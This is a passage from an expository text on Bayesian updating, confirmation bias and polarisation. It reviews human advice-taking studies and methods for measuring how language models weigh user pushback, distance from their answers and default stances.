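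### A listener who doubts the source

Suppose a listener estimates some quantity at 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and a source reports a number. The listener thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the source is reliable, in which case its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Otherwise, it is equally likely to report any number from 0 to 1,000, whatever the true value.

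A listener who was certain that the source was reliable would move halfway to the reported number, because the two variances are equal. A listener who was certain that it knew nothing would stay at 100. This listener is unsure, and should move by

$$\text{shift}=r(d)\,\frac{d}{2},$$

where $d$ is the distance of the report from 100 and $r(d)$ is the probability that the source is reliable, given that it reported this number. Bayes' rule gives

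$$r(d)=\frac{0.8\,f(d)}{0.8\,f(d)+0.2\times 0.001},\qquad f(d)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{400\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/400}.$$

The function $f(d)$ gives the likelihood that a reliable source reports a number at distance $d$ from the listener's estimate. Its variance is 200 because the listener's estimate and the source's report can each be wrong, with a variance of 100. For a source that knows nothing, the likelihood is 0.001 at every distance.

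| Report | Probability that the source is reliable | Shift in the estimate | Share of the gap closed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 110 | 99% | 4.9 | 49% |
| 120 | 98% | 9.8 | 49% |
| 135 | 84% | 14.7 | 42% |
| 140 | 67% | 13.5 | 34% |
| 150 | 18% | 4.5 | 9% |
| 160 | 1% | 0.4 | 0.7% |

A claim of 110 moves the estimate by about 4.9, and a claim of 160 moves it by about 0.4. The share of the gap closed falls with distance, and the shift itself peaks at a distance of about 35 and then drops sharply, even though the listener has no stake in the answer and has made no mistake. Neither pattern alone therefore shows confirmation bias in a person or a language model, although the second is more specific and might look like better evidence.

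The distance at which the discount sets in depends on the listener as well as the source. In this example, the listener thinks the source is as likely to be guessing as not when the report is about 44 away. That distance would be 37 if the listener's initial trust were 0.5 instead of 0.8, and 56 if it were 0.99. Doubling the listener's own standard deviation to 20 has a larger effect, raising the distance from 44 to 65. Other things being equal, people who know little about a subject should therefore follow distant claims further than people who know a lot.

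### Heavy tails and bounded confidence

A source that sometimes guesses has errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution. The shape of the tails determines how far a distant claim moves the listener. If the errors are normal, the listener moves the same fraction of the way toward any claim, however distant. If they follow a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink more slowly, the shift levels off as claims get more extreme. It never exceeds 14.1 when the listener's prior and the source's errors both have standard deviations of 10. With still heavier tails, as in Baker's symmetric model, very distant claims have almost no effect.

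Expecting large errors is often sensible. Baker points out that in more than half of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, those results vary more than their stated errors allow. But this doesn't justify discounting a distant claim if the listener expects more gross errors than the source makes. A source that never guesses may really have measured 160, and a listener who moves by 0.4 then disregards a good measurement.

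Martins (2008), in *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models*, used the same combination of a normal distribution and a uniform one to derive bounded confidence, the rule by which people ignore opinions beyond a fixed distance. Each person in the model holds an opinion between 0 and 1 with some uncertainty $\sigma$, and assumes that anyone they meet is equally uncertain. When person $i$ hears the opinion of person $j$, the new opinion is

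$$x_i' = p^*\,\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}+(1-p^*)\,x_i,$$

where $p^*$ plays the part of $r(d)$ above. Replacing the smooth decline of $p^*$ with a sudden drop from one to zero gives bounded confidence. (The printed formula for $p^*$ has $\sigma^2$ where the exact calculation has $2\sigma^2$. With the printed version, a claim of 160 in the example would move the estimate by less than 0.0001.)

Martins simulated 10,000 people who all kept a fixed uncertainty $\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.02$ they ended up with seven separate opinions, and with $\sigma=0.1$ they reached consensus. Changing the initial trust from 0.7 to 0.99 made little difference. So lasting disagreement can come from a rule that is reasonable for each exchange. *A Bayesian Framework for Opinion Updates* (Martins, 2008) presents several other traditional models of opinion as special cases or approximations of Bayesian ones.

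The derivation is weaker as an argument that people who ignore distant opinions are being rational. Martins added the uninformed speaker to get a mechanism like bounded confidence, and says that the people in the model are not Bayesian agents. They treat each conversation as independent evidence, although the people they talk to have been influencing one another. They also remember only a mean and a variance. When Martins let them update their uncertainty as well, the average uncertainty fell from 0.1 to about 0.000016 in a run with 20,000 people and 10 million conversations. It fell mostly because people counted the same information many times, and by the end they dismissed even opinions very close to their own.

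A single distant claim can make a listener less confident. In the worked example, a report of 140 raises the listener's standard deviation from 10 to 12.4, calculated using Martins's formula for the new variance and the corrected $p^*$. This happens because the listener no longer knows whether to believe the source. Combining two sources with known, normally distributed errors always makes the listener more confident, so an experimenter could detect this kind of doubt by measuring confidence as well as the estimate.

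### What a surprising claim does to trust

In the example, a report of 160 cut the listener's trust in the source from 80% to about 1%. If reliability is a lasting trait of the source, that loss carries over to its later claims. If the same source then reports 110 on a separate occasion, that report moves the estimate by about 2, compared with 4.9 if it had been the source's first.

Yes-or-no questions work differently, which matters for any test that uses them. Suppose a source tells the truth if it is reliable, which has probability 0.8, and otherwise tosses a coin. If it says no, the log-odds of yes fall by 2.20 whatever the listener thought beforehand, because the source had a 10% chance of saying no if the true answer is yes and a 90% chance if it is no. A listener who gave yes a probability of 50% drops to 10%, and one who gave it 99% drops to about 92%. The listener at 99% also concludes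 that the source probably tossed a coin, since trust falls from 80% to 7%, but the log-odds still fall by the full 2.20.

The same is true of the numerical example, though it is hard to see from the estimate alone. A report of 160 is about 160 times as likely if the true value is 160 as if it is 100, whatever the listener believes. The estimate stays near 100 because the listener initially thought 100 was about 66 million times as plausible as 160. Strictly speaking, an unbiased listener gives the distant claim its full weight, but their prior belief outweighs it.

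This calculation gives a sharper criterion than distance. Prior weight measures how strongly the log-odds before a claim carry over into the log-odds after it. It is exactly one for a listener who only doubts the source. If it is above one, the claim loses force because the listener finds it unlikely, which ordinary doubt about the source does not explain. The calculation assumes that the listener's trust in the source is separate from their opinion on the question. This assumption fails for someone who believes both that a treatment works and that the researchers who study it are biased against it.

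### When the same evidence should drive people apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, studied what happens when such background beliefs are linked to the evidence. They used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables affect one another, with the probabilities involved. They assumed that two people agree on the network and its conditional probabilities, and differ only in their starting beliefs about the variables that nothing else in the network influences.

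If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, the two people must change their beliefs in the same direction, because they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis and therefore on which hypothesis it favours. They can move in opposite directions only if some other factor also affects the evidence, and not just through its effect on the hypothesis. For example, two people may look at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. If one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, they will draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

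Jern and colleagues applied this to the death penalty experiment of Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents read one study on each side. In one of their networks, the further factor is the consensus among experts. If the consensus is correct, a study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time. If the consensus is wrong, researchers' bias interferes and a study reaches the right conclusion only 50% of the time. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder and 80% confident that the experts believe it doesn't. Bob holds the opposite views on both.

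With these probabilities, one study on each side raises Alice's confidence in deterrence from 80% to 88% and lowers Bob's from 20% to 12%. Conflicting results are more common when the experts are wrong, so Alice takes them as evidence that the experts are wrong. Because she thinks the experts reject deterrence, she becomes more confident in it. The result depends heavily on both people thinking that the experts disagree with them. If Alice had thought there was an 80% chance that the experts shared her view, the same two studies would have lowered her confidence to 69%.

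In another of their networks, researchers need not be biased. People hold opinions about where the deterrent effect falls on a four-step scale of strength. A study usually finds the true strength but sometimes finds one of the others at random. With the paper's numbers, Alice starts out 80% confident that the effect is strong, then reads one study that found a very weak effect and another that found a very strong one. She treats the very weak result as probably spurious and ends at about 85%. This is close to the worked example at the start of the section, except that the question is only which half of the scale is right.

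The two networks show that the 1979 results do not prove the participants were irrational, which is weaker than showing they were rational. Jern and colleagues do not claim that either network describes what the participants thought, and nobody asked the participants what they believed about expert consensus. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, also argue that people can polarise while evaluating evidence without bias.

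Jern and colleagues ran an experiment with 417 online participants, using invented diseases to control what people assumed. Participants saw a chart of how often four diseases, two in each of two classes, had occurred among 1,000 earlier patients with the same symptoms. They judged which class a new patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result pointed to the most common disease in the favoured class and the other to a rare disease, so a Bayesian should have dismissed the second result and become more confident. In another condition, the results pointed to diseases that should have made a Bayesian less confident. In a control condition, the results indicated only the class of disease and should have cancelled out.

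Participants shifted in the predicted directions, but many individuals did not follow the Bayesian answer. Among those who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became surer when they should have, compared with 22% in the control condition. When they should have become less sure, 63% did, compared with 39%. Without that question, people who should have become surer most often became less sure. Bias towards one's first opinion is a poor explanation of that error, because it would work against becoming less sure.

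This kind of explanation also has a limit, because although a Bayesian can become surer after mixed evidence, she cannot expect in advance to become surer on average. Before reading two studies, Alice can work out that she would be 96% confident if both were favourable, 88% if one were, and 54% if neither were. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these average exactly 80%, her present confidence. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, argues that standard Bayesian assumptions therefore make predictable polarisation irrational, whatever background beliefs one adds. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, and so rejects those assumptions. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whatever colour comes up, which is irrational on their account too.

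### How people weigh distant advice

Experiments on advice come closest to the numerical example. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked students for the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimate, and let them revise their own. Students earned a bonus for accurate final answers. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a student moves, so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

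In the opening study, 30 students received estimates drawn at random from earlier participants who were about as accurate as they were. They gave this advice an average weight of 0.27. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the weights that would have worked best, which averaged 0.44. People therefore gave advice too little weight in general, but adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced their errors by only a further 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Yaniv suggests that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's, which would produce the pattern even if they had no wish to be proved right.

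Two further studies varied how far the advice was from the participant's own estimate. One, with 48 students, used other people's real estimates, which were on average 24, 50 or 94 years away. The other, with 76 students, used computer-generated advice about 18, 43 or 72 years away. Yaniv split the participants by how accurate their first answers had been.

| Source of advice | Participants | Near | Intermediate | Far |
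|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Other people | More knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Other people | Less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Computer | More knowledgeable | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computer | Less knowledgeable | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With real advice, only the more knowledgeable participants gave less weight to distant estimates. This is roughly what the worked example implies, since a person with a narrower range of plausible answers has more reason to doubt a distant one. The less knowledgeable participants also gained more from advice, with their errors falling by 27%, compared with 6% for the others. With computer-generated advice, the weight given to estimates fell with distance at about the same rate in both groups, so the support for a rational explanation is mixed.

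Multiplying the weights by the average distances gives a rough estimate of how far people moved. The more knowledgeable participants moved about 8 years towards near advice from other people, 14 towards intermediate advice and 16 towards far advice. The weight they gave the advice fell by half, but the shift kept growing, so the data do not show the sharp drop in movement that would occur if participants strongly suspected their advisers of guessing.

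Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, argued that three categories of distance were too coarse to show how the weight people give advice changes with its distance from their own estimate. In the first of their six experiments, 27 students estimated flight distances between European capitals. They then saw advice, supposedly from someone ranked 7th out of 100, that differed from their estimate by 5% to 75%, in steps of 5%. They gave very near advice little weight. As the distance increased, the weight rose steeply and then declined slowly. When the advice was closest, participants kept their original answer about 80% of the time, but they became more confident in it, an effect that their estimates alone would not show.

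The shift grew almost in proportion to distance and never shrank. A later experiment with 39 students extended the range to 150% and gave half of them an adviser ranked 78th. The shift still grew steadily. Distant advice lost weight only when it came from the better adviser, which looks like the opposite of what doubt about the source should produce. However, the weaker adviser's advice had less weight to lose. Participants may also have seen this adviser as always imprecise rather than as someone who occasionally guesses, and constant imprecision calls for a low but constant weight.

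Schultze and colleagues disagree with Yaniv about whether the weight people give advice falls steadily with distance, starting from the nearest advice. Both find a modest decline at longer distances, and neither finds that people shift their estimates less in absolute terms as advice gets further away. A test of language models that included only very near and moderately distant claims could find the weight rising with distance, as it did for the students Schultze and colleagues tested.

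### Polarisation and backfire

Advice about flight distances is unlikely to upset anyone, but the claim that contrary evidence strengthens people's existing views comes from research on political and moral questions, especially Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They selected 48 of 151 Stanford undergraduates for strong and consistent views on the death penalty, 24 on each side. After reading two invented studies with their criticisms and replies, participants rated the change in their attitudes on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against.

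The design weakens that result because participants estimated their own change in attitude and all read the same mixed evidence, with no comparison group. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, repeated the procedure with 118 online participants and got the same pattern, with reported shifts of 2.6 and −3.1. But they note that no replication that measured attitudes before and after the evidence had found polarisation. The original data also contain a hint of the opposite, since both groups reported moving in the direction of each study's result after seeing only the bare result.

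In their death penalty experiment, Guess and Coppock then randomly assigned 686 people to read two studies each, in varying combinations of favourable, unfavourable and inconclusive results. According to the corrected estimates in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, each unfavourable study lowered supporters' approval of the death penalty by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale, and each favourable study raised it by only 0.02. Going from two unfavourable studies to two favourable ones would raise approval by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. Both groups moved towards the evidence, and supporters, if anything, responded more to the studies that contradicted them.

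An experiment on the minimum wage, with 1,169 people, gave a similar result. Arguments for a higher wage moved opponents up by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale and supporters by 0.35. Arguments against it moved supporters down by 0.48 and opponents by a statistically insignificant 0.13. Each group moved more in response to opposing arguments, which is the reverse of what directional discounting predicts. Supporters already averaged 6.3 out of 7 and had little room to rise, which complicates the comparison somewhat, but opponents averaged about 3 and had room to fall.

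Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide people who moved the wrong way. They also cite a finding that correcting misperceptions about vaccines made hesitant people less willing to vaccinate, which a later study replicated. But when researchers ran 36 versions of a well-known experiment in which political corrections had backfired, they found a backfire in only one. Corrections seem to backfire in some cases, but rarely.

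*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) draws on 23 survey experiments and concludes that opposed groups respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same small amount. This counts against the mechanism in Rabin and Schrag's model, in which people misread contrary evidence as support. The implications for discounting by distance are less clear. An argument for a higher minimum wage, for example, has no position on the opinion scale, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap between their view and the argument a reader closed. If the argument were placed at the favourable end of the scale, equal shifts would mean that opponents, who start further away, closed a smaller share of the gap.

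### Telling bias from reasonable discounting

Doubt about a source can explain why its more distant claims have less influence, so an experimenter needs evidence of the source's reliability other than the participant's reaction to it. In the worked example, a shift of 0.4 towards a report of 160 is correct if the source guesses a fifth of the time. If the source never guesses and its errors have a standard deviation of 10, the correct shift is 30. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the shift alone whether a listener is biased. Yaniv needed the true dates to show that people underweighted advice, and Jern and colleagues could call some responses mistaken only because participants had seen how common each disease was.

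Telling participants how accurate the source is helps, but it is only enough if they believe it. Experimenters could instead show participants the source's record on other questions, so that their trust is based on information the experimenter also has.

An experimenter should also compare contrary evidence with supporting evidence of equal strength. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a yes-or-no answer and hears one claim for it and one against, from independent sources that are each right 70% of the time. The likelihood ratios, 7/3 and 3/7, cancel, so confidence should return to 80%, even if the person doubts both sources equally. Ending at 85% would be a sign of bias, unless the person had a reason, like Alice's, to think sources on one side were less reliable. Fixing the sources' reliability in advance removes most such reasons.

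For numerical estimates, the equivalent is a pair of claims on either side of the current opinion. Suppose a person's estimate is 100 and they have said that the true value is above 90. A report of 80 contradicts what they said, and a report of 120 supports it. Symmetric discounting would move the estimate 9.8 toward the report in either case. If the person moves readily toward 120 but not toward 80, they are discounting by direction, and doubt about the source does not explain the difference.

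However, equal distance is only a rough guide to equal strength. Yaniv's participants gave more weight to computer-generated advice that pointed towards the true date than to advice equally far away in the wrong direction. Among the more knowledgeable participants, the weights for far advice were 0.27 when it pointed towards the true date and 0.18 when it pointed away. These participants evidently knew something they didn't express in their single best estimate, perhaps that the event was more likely to be later than earlier. An experimenter can allow for some of this by asking for a range as well as a best estimate.

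Holding an opinion may also lead people to discount claims more than their knowledge justifies. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked people to estimate a food's calories using other people's estimates. One group could form their own estimate first, and the other could not. Both groups saw the same estimates, so a difference in how they combined them would suggest that having an opinion was the cause.

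## What counts as evidence, distance and prior opinion in a conversation

In Yaniv's experiments, the student's estimate, the advice and the gap between them were all numbers of years, so it was clear what discounting by distance would mean. In a conversation with a language model, however, a user may dispute an answer without offering another, there are several ways to measure the gap between two answers, and it is often unclear what the model's opinion was before the user objected. An experimenter has to define evidence, distance and prior opinion before testing the rule, and these choices can change the result.

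### What the user contributes

The rule is easiest to apply to a counter-claim. If the model answers 25.3 degrees and the user says 16.8, the two answers are 8.5 degrees apart, and applying the rule requires only that distance and an assumption about how reliable the user is.

The effect of distance is harder to isolate when the user gives reasons. Suppose the user adds that the village's country lies entirely south of 23 degrees. A model that accepts this should abandon 25.3, and should do so just as readily if the user had claimed 22.9 instead of 16.8. The force of the reason depends on whether it is true and what it rules out, not on how far apart the two answers are. Good arguments for 16.8 and for 60 are bound to differ, and if the reasons in an experiment vary along with the distance, we can't attribute the results to distance. It is safer to leave reasons out, or to use one that fits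 every claim equally well, such as "I looked it up".

A user might go further and paste in coordinates from a mapping service. A reported tool result resembles Baker's blood-pressure readings, but its errors are distributed differently. A mapping service is usually right to several decimal places, but when it is wrong, it may have found another village of the same name hundreds of kilometres away. If the model's own estimate of the latitude was rough, a result 8 degrees from its answer should be trusted nearly as much as one 0.1 degrees away. The model also depends on the user to report the result faithfully. If the service is right 99% of the time and users copy it correctly 90% of the time, the pasted figure is right about 89% of the time.

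Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, also compared evidence presented as fact with the same evidence presented as hearsay. Models read a description of a scene and a hypothesis about it, then one more sentence that made the hypothesis either more or less likely. The sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the hearsay wording, the models' probabilities moved less in the expected direction. The difference was 2.0 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 4.8 for OLMo-2-7B and 5.4 for gpt-6.1-sol. The share of movements in the wrong direction also rose, from 16% to 22% in OLMo-2. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of some updates as well as their size. Random variation between replies might explain part of the change in direction, since it can more easily reverse a smaller shift.

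### A challenge with no position

Since "Are you sure?" has no distance from 25.3, the natural way to repair the rule is to read the challenge as evidence that the answer is wrong. Write $L$ for the probability that a user challenges a right answer, divided by the probability that a user challenges a wrong one. If the model gives its answer a probability of $p$, Bayes' rule lowers it to

$$p'=\frac{pL}{pL+1-p}.$$

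Suppose the model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and users challenge 20% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Then $L$ is one half, and a challenge to A lowers its probability to 67%. The challenge doesn't favour B over C, so they keep their 3 to 1 ratio and rise to 25% and 8%. The model should keep A, and should switch to B only if users challenge wrong answers more than 5.3 times as often as right ones.

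This repair also supplies a kind of distance, because a challenge can be more or less probable under the model's prior opinion. Here the challenge means that A is wrong, to which the model assigns a 20% probability. A model that discounts improbable claims would give the challenge less weight the higher the probability it assigned to its own answer. However, the repair does not supply a distance in degrees. If the model's opinion is a bell curve centred on 25.3, learning that 25.3 is wrong moves some probability from the middle to both sides, so the variance grows but the mean stays the same. "That seems too high" gives a direction but no distance, so it is useful for testing directional discounting separately.

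The repaired rule is still awkward to apply to experiments. Researchers usually challenge every answer, right or wrong, as Lee did. The challenge then carries no information about whether the answer is correct, but nothing in the conversation indicates this.

A challenge may also change an answer without acting as evidence, because the model attempts the question again. If a model answers A in 70% of independent attempts and B in the rest, a fresh attempt will replace A with B 30% of the time, even if the model gives the user's doubt no weight. Lee's result fits this explanation, since the challenge improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy only when the model had room to work through the question again. An experimenter can measure this rate by asking the same question in new conversations. Only switching beyond that rate needs to be explained by a rule for how the model weighs the user's doubt.

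### Three measures of distance

The simplest measure of distance is the numerical gap, which works for latitudes and dates. For opinions, researchers usually count steps on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A third measure is how low a probability the model assigns to the claim, which also works for answers with no natural order, such as the names of diseases.

These measures can rank the same claims in opposite orders. Suppose a user asks when a certain politician won a US presidential election, and the model gives 1960 a probability of 70% and 1968 a probability of 29%. If the user says 1961, the claim is one year from the model's answer but impossible, because there was no presidential election that year. If the user says 1968, the claim is eight years away but plausible. A model that rejects 1961 and accepts 1968 seems to favour distant claims if an experimenter counts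 years, but seems to reject improbable ones if the experimenter uses the model's own probabilities.

When an opinion follows a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the two measures agree on which claims are further away, but not by how much. The improbability of a claim $x$, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability density, is

$$\frac{(x-m)^2}{2s^2}+\log\!\left(s\sqrt{2\pi}\right).$$

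The distance between a claim and a model's prior opinion grows with the square of the gap between the claim and the model's answer, and it also depends on how sure the model was. If the prior opinion has a standard deviation $s$ of 4 degrees, a claim 8.5 degrees from the answer is 2.1 standard deviations away, but if $s$ is 10, the same claim is only 0.85 away. Two models that give the same answer and then receive the same claim can therefore be at very different distances from it.

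Measuring distance by improbability also has a drawback, because a strong prior outweighs an improbable claim even without discounting. A test that uses this measure therefore has to look for a prior weight above one.

Opinion scales have endpoints, which limit how far a claim can be from a model's opinion. On a scale from −2 to +2, a claim can be four steps from an opinion of +2 but at most two steps from an opinion of 0. The most distant claims therefore always involve an extreme opinion, so an apparent effect of distance may be an effect of extremity. Steps that look equal may also differ in size. On a probability scale, the moves from 50% to 55% and from 94% to 99% are both 5 points, but in log-odds they are 0.20 and 1.84, so the second requires much stronger evidence.

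### Three candidates for the prior opinion

All of these distances are measured from the model's prior opinion, which could be at least three things. It could be the stated answer, 25.3, which is in the model's context when it replies to the user. It could be the answer distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers under a neutral prompt. Or it could be the default stance, which is the position the model tends towards when nobody has assigned it an opinion.

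The choice can decide whether a reply counts as sycophantic. Suppose a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a model's answer of 25.3. If the model gave 25.3 a probability of 80%, it should keep its answer, as in the earlier calculation. If it gave 25.3 only 60%, that probability should drop to 39% and the model should switch. The stated answer is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether a switch was excessive.

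The candidates also predict different results when an experimenter interferes with the conversation.

| If the prior is the | Restarting the conversation | Rewording the question | Hiding the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | The model defends whatever it answers this time | No change while the earlier answer stays in view | Resistance disappears |
| Answer distribution | Same resistance on average | Resistance changes if the probabilities change | No change |
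| Default stance | No change | No change | No change |

Hiding the first answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did, is the most direct test of whether the stated answer matters. Another test is to see what the model does after pushback changes its answer from 25.3 to 16.8. If the stated answer is the prior, the model should now resist pushback on 16.8 as firmly as it did on 25.3, but if the default stance is the prior, it should drift back toward 25.3 once the user stops pressing.

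The answer distribution is harder to separate from the default stance, because the obvious way to find a default stance is to ask a neutral question repeatedly and average the answers. An experimenter can separate them by changing the answer distribution with an assigned opinion, such as by prompting the model to think that climate change is unimportant. If the new distribution is the model's prior, the model should keep the assigned opinion until evidence changes it. A default stance would pull the model back even without evidence.

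A model's answer distribution can change when a question is reworded. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when questions were reworded without changing their meaning. More answers changed than this loss shows, because some paraphrases turned wrong answers into right ones.

A model's own answers can also change the distribution. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and calculated its probabilities at each step. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although the model had learned nothing new about the question. Much of the drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers from separate runs. Few users ask for repeated answers to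 the same question, so the size of the drift may not carry over to ordinary chats. Still, if an experimenter measures probabilities before the first answer and again after the objection, some of the change may be unrelated to the objection. A control conversation without pushback would help measure how much of the change occurs anyway.

### The pull of the default stance

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, assigned opinions to models to compare the influence of the default stance with that of another speaker. They had two copies of the same model discuss a topic for five rounds, using six models and twelve topics, ranging from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each copy started with an opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), given as a short monologue expressing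 that view. They ran every pairing of starting opinions 25 times on each topic.

After each round, they asked both copies to rate the statement under discussion, and kept this question out of the copies' later conversation. They averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each. They also asked about the negated statement to distinguish a real stance, which should reverse the rating, from a tendency to agree with both versions.

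They then fitted a rule to the shifts. A speaker with opinion $x_i$, talking to one with opinion $x_j$, should on average move by

$$\alpha(x_j-x_i)+\beta_{\text{topic}}(b-x_i)+\beta_{\text{agree}}(2-x_i)+\beta_{\text{anchor}}(x_{\text{first}}-x_i).$$

Here $b$ is the default stance on the topic and $x_{\text{first}}$ is the opening speaker's original opinion, which affects only the other speaker. The coefficients measure the strength of each pull, and each pull fades over the rounds at its own rate.

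Without such a rule, a shared default stance is easily mistaken for persuasion. Suppose the default stance is 1.5, its pull has strength 0.4, and nothing else has any effect. Speakers who start at −2 and 0 move to −0.6 and 0.6. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.2, although neither has influenced the other.

The default stance was generally the strongest influence, and taken alone it explained more of the shifts than any other term in all six models. The other speaker's influence usually came second, although it tended to be larger than that of the default stance in GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4.1-fast. Those two models also moved the least, so their result partly reflects that the default stance influenced them only weakly. In five of the six models, speakers ended closer together than they began, mostly because of movement in the first round or two. In Grok the gap stayed roughly constant,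 and on average none of the models polarised.

The default stances were near the scientific consensus where one existed, and closer to neutral on matters of taste. They broadly matched what the model said when it had no assigned opinion. As a further check, Brockers and colleagues trained five versions of the model Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement. The versions' default stances shifted in line with their training.

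The stated rating also didn't show how certain a model was. A rating of 0 might come from a model that puts all its probability on "neither agree nor disagree" or from one that spreads it evenly over all five options. Brockers and colleagues measured this spread as entropy, which is 0 bits in the first case and 2.32 in the second. Higher entropy went with more variable shifts afterwards, with correlations from 0.38 in Llama to 0.95 in Qwen. This is a reason to record the whole answer distribution instead of a single rating.

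The default stance can also distort a test of distance. A speaker assigned −2 on vaccination who meets one assigned +2 will probably move a long way, but the default stance lies in the same direction and may cause most of that movement. An experimenter could avoid this by placing claims at equal distances on both sides of the model's opinion. The fitted rule can't be used to test the effect of distance because it assumes that the other speaker's influence grows in proportion to distance. Brockers and colleagues suggest testing a bounded-confidence cut-off in future work.

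### Opinions outside the starting range

Averaging rules keep every opinion within the starting range, but Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that language models' opinions often move outside it. They gave three copies of a model a list of symptoms and asked each copy for the five most likely diseases, with probabilities. In each of five further rounds, every copy saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, then revised its answer. They ran ten cases three times with each of three models.

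With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama run, it rose from 0.60 to 0.93. The difference between models depends on the margin, because the probability rose at least 0.02 above the highest starting value in about 75% of runs for all three.

Pokharel and Dantu explain this by a hidden anchor, an opinion that keeps pulling the model whatever its neighbour says:

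$$x_i'=x_i+\alpha(x_j-x_i)+\beta_i(b_i-x_i).$$

This rule resembles Brockers and colleagues' rule, with the anchor $b_i$ in place of the default stance. If $\beta_i$ is zero, it reduces to ordinary averaging. If the anchor equals the copy's starting opinion, it becomes an older rule in which people stay partly attached to their first view. In both cases, opinions stay within the range of the starting opinions.

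A rule with more adjustable parts will always fit the data better, so Pokharel and Dantu fitted each rule to two runs of a case and used it to predict the third. For Llama, the anchor rule explained 44% of the variance in the changes, compared with about 5% for the simpler rules. For Qwen, it did no better than the simpler rules (8% against 10%), and for gpt-oss, it did worse than always predicting the average change. The evidence for an anchor therefore comes from one model on one task. Pokharel and Dantu also stress that they inferred the anchor from the models' answers, not from their internal activity.

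Bayes' rule can also move opinions outside their starting range. If two people start at 50% and each reaches 60% from separate evidence, adding their evidence together should put both at 69%. Three copies of one model that read the same symptoms have no separate evidence, but they may respond to agreement as if they did. None of the rules Pokharel and Dantu compared adds up evidence this way, so a model that overcounts agreement might look like one with an anchor.

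If Llama does have an anchor, it complicates the choice of prior. These copies had no assigned opinion, so their first answers were neutral, yet the estimated anchors typically lay 0.33 beyond the range of those answers. Measuring distance from the first answer would then mean measuring from a position the model was already moving away from.

### How the question changes the measured update

The form of the question can matter as much as the evidence. Besides asking directly for one probability, Jhang asked models for five estimates, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. With the same evidence, this method reduced the average shift in the expected direction from 18.6 to 10.7 points in Qwen3-8B, from 20.0 to 6.3 in OLMo-2 and from 25.3 to 22.8 in gpt-6.1-sol.

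Single estimates tend to be close to 0% or 100%. When Jhang asked directly, 42% of OLMo-2's answers were at most 5% or at least 95%, compared with 5% under the five-estimate method. Averaging moves estimates towards the middle, which shrinks the shifts, but it can't fully explain why they are smaller. OLMo-2's highest-weighted estimate alone moved by only about 5.5 points, and far more of its answers moved in the wrong direction. The material specifies only the direction of the update, so Jhang doesn't say which method gets the size right.

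Either method could produce a false result in a test of confirmation bias. A model that already reports 100% can't go higher, so supporting evidence will seem to have no effect, while contrary evidence can lower the probability as far as 0%. That would look like the opposite of confirmation bias. Rounded answers can also hide small shifts and make a model look unresponsive to evidence. With direct questions, the two smaller models' reported probabilities didn't change at all after 16% to 29% of the sentences.

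Asking may even change the state the experimenter wants to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared models' ratings of their own emotional states with probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a state from a model's internal activity. After a request for a rating, the probe reading was typically 3.1 standard deviations away from its reading after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the reading just as much. The study covered emotional states in models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for factual opinions. It is still a good reason to measure the prior in a separate conversation, as Jhang did, or to remove the question afterwards, as Brockers and colleagues did.

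### Whether models have stable beliefs

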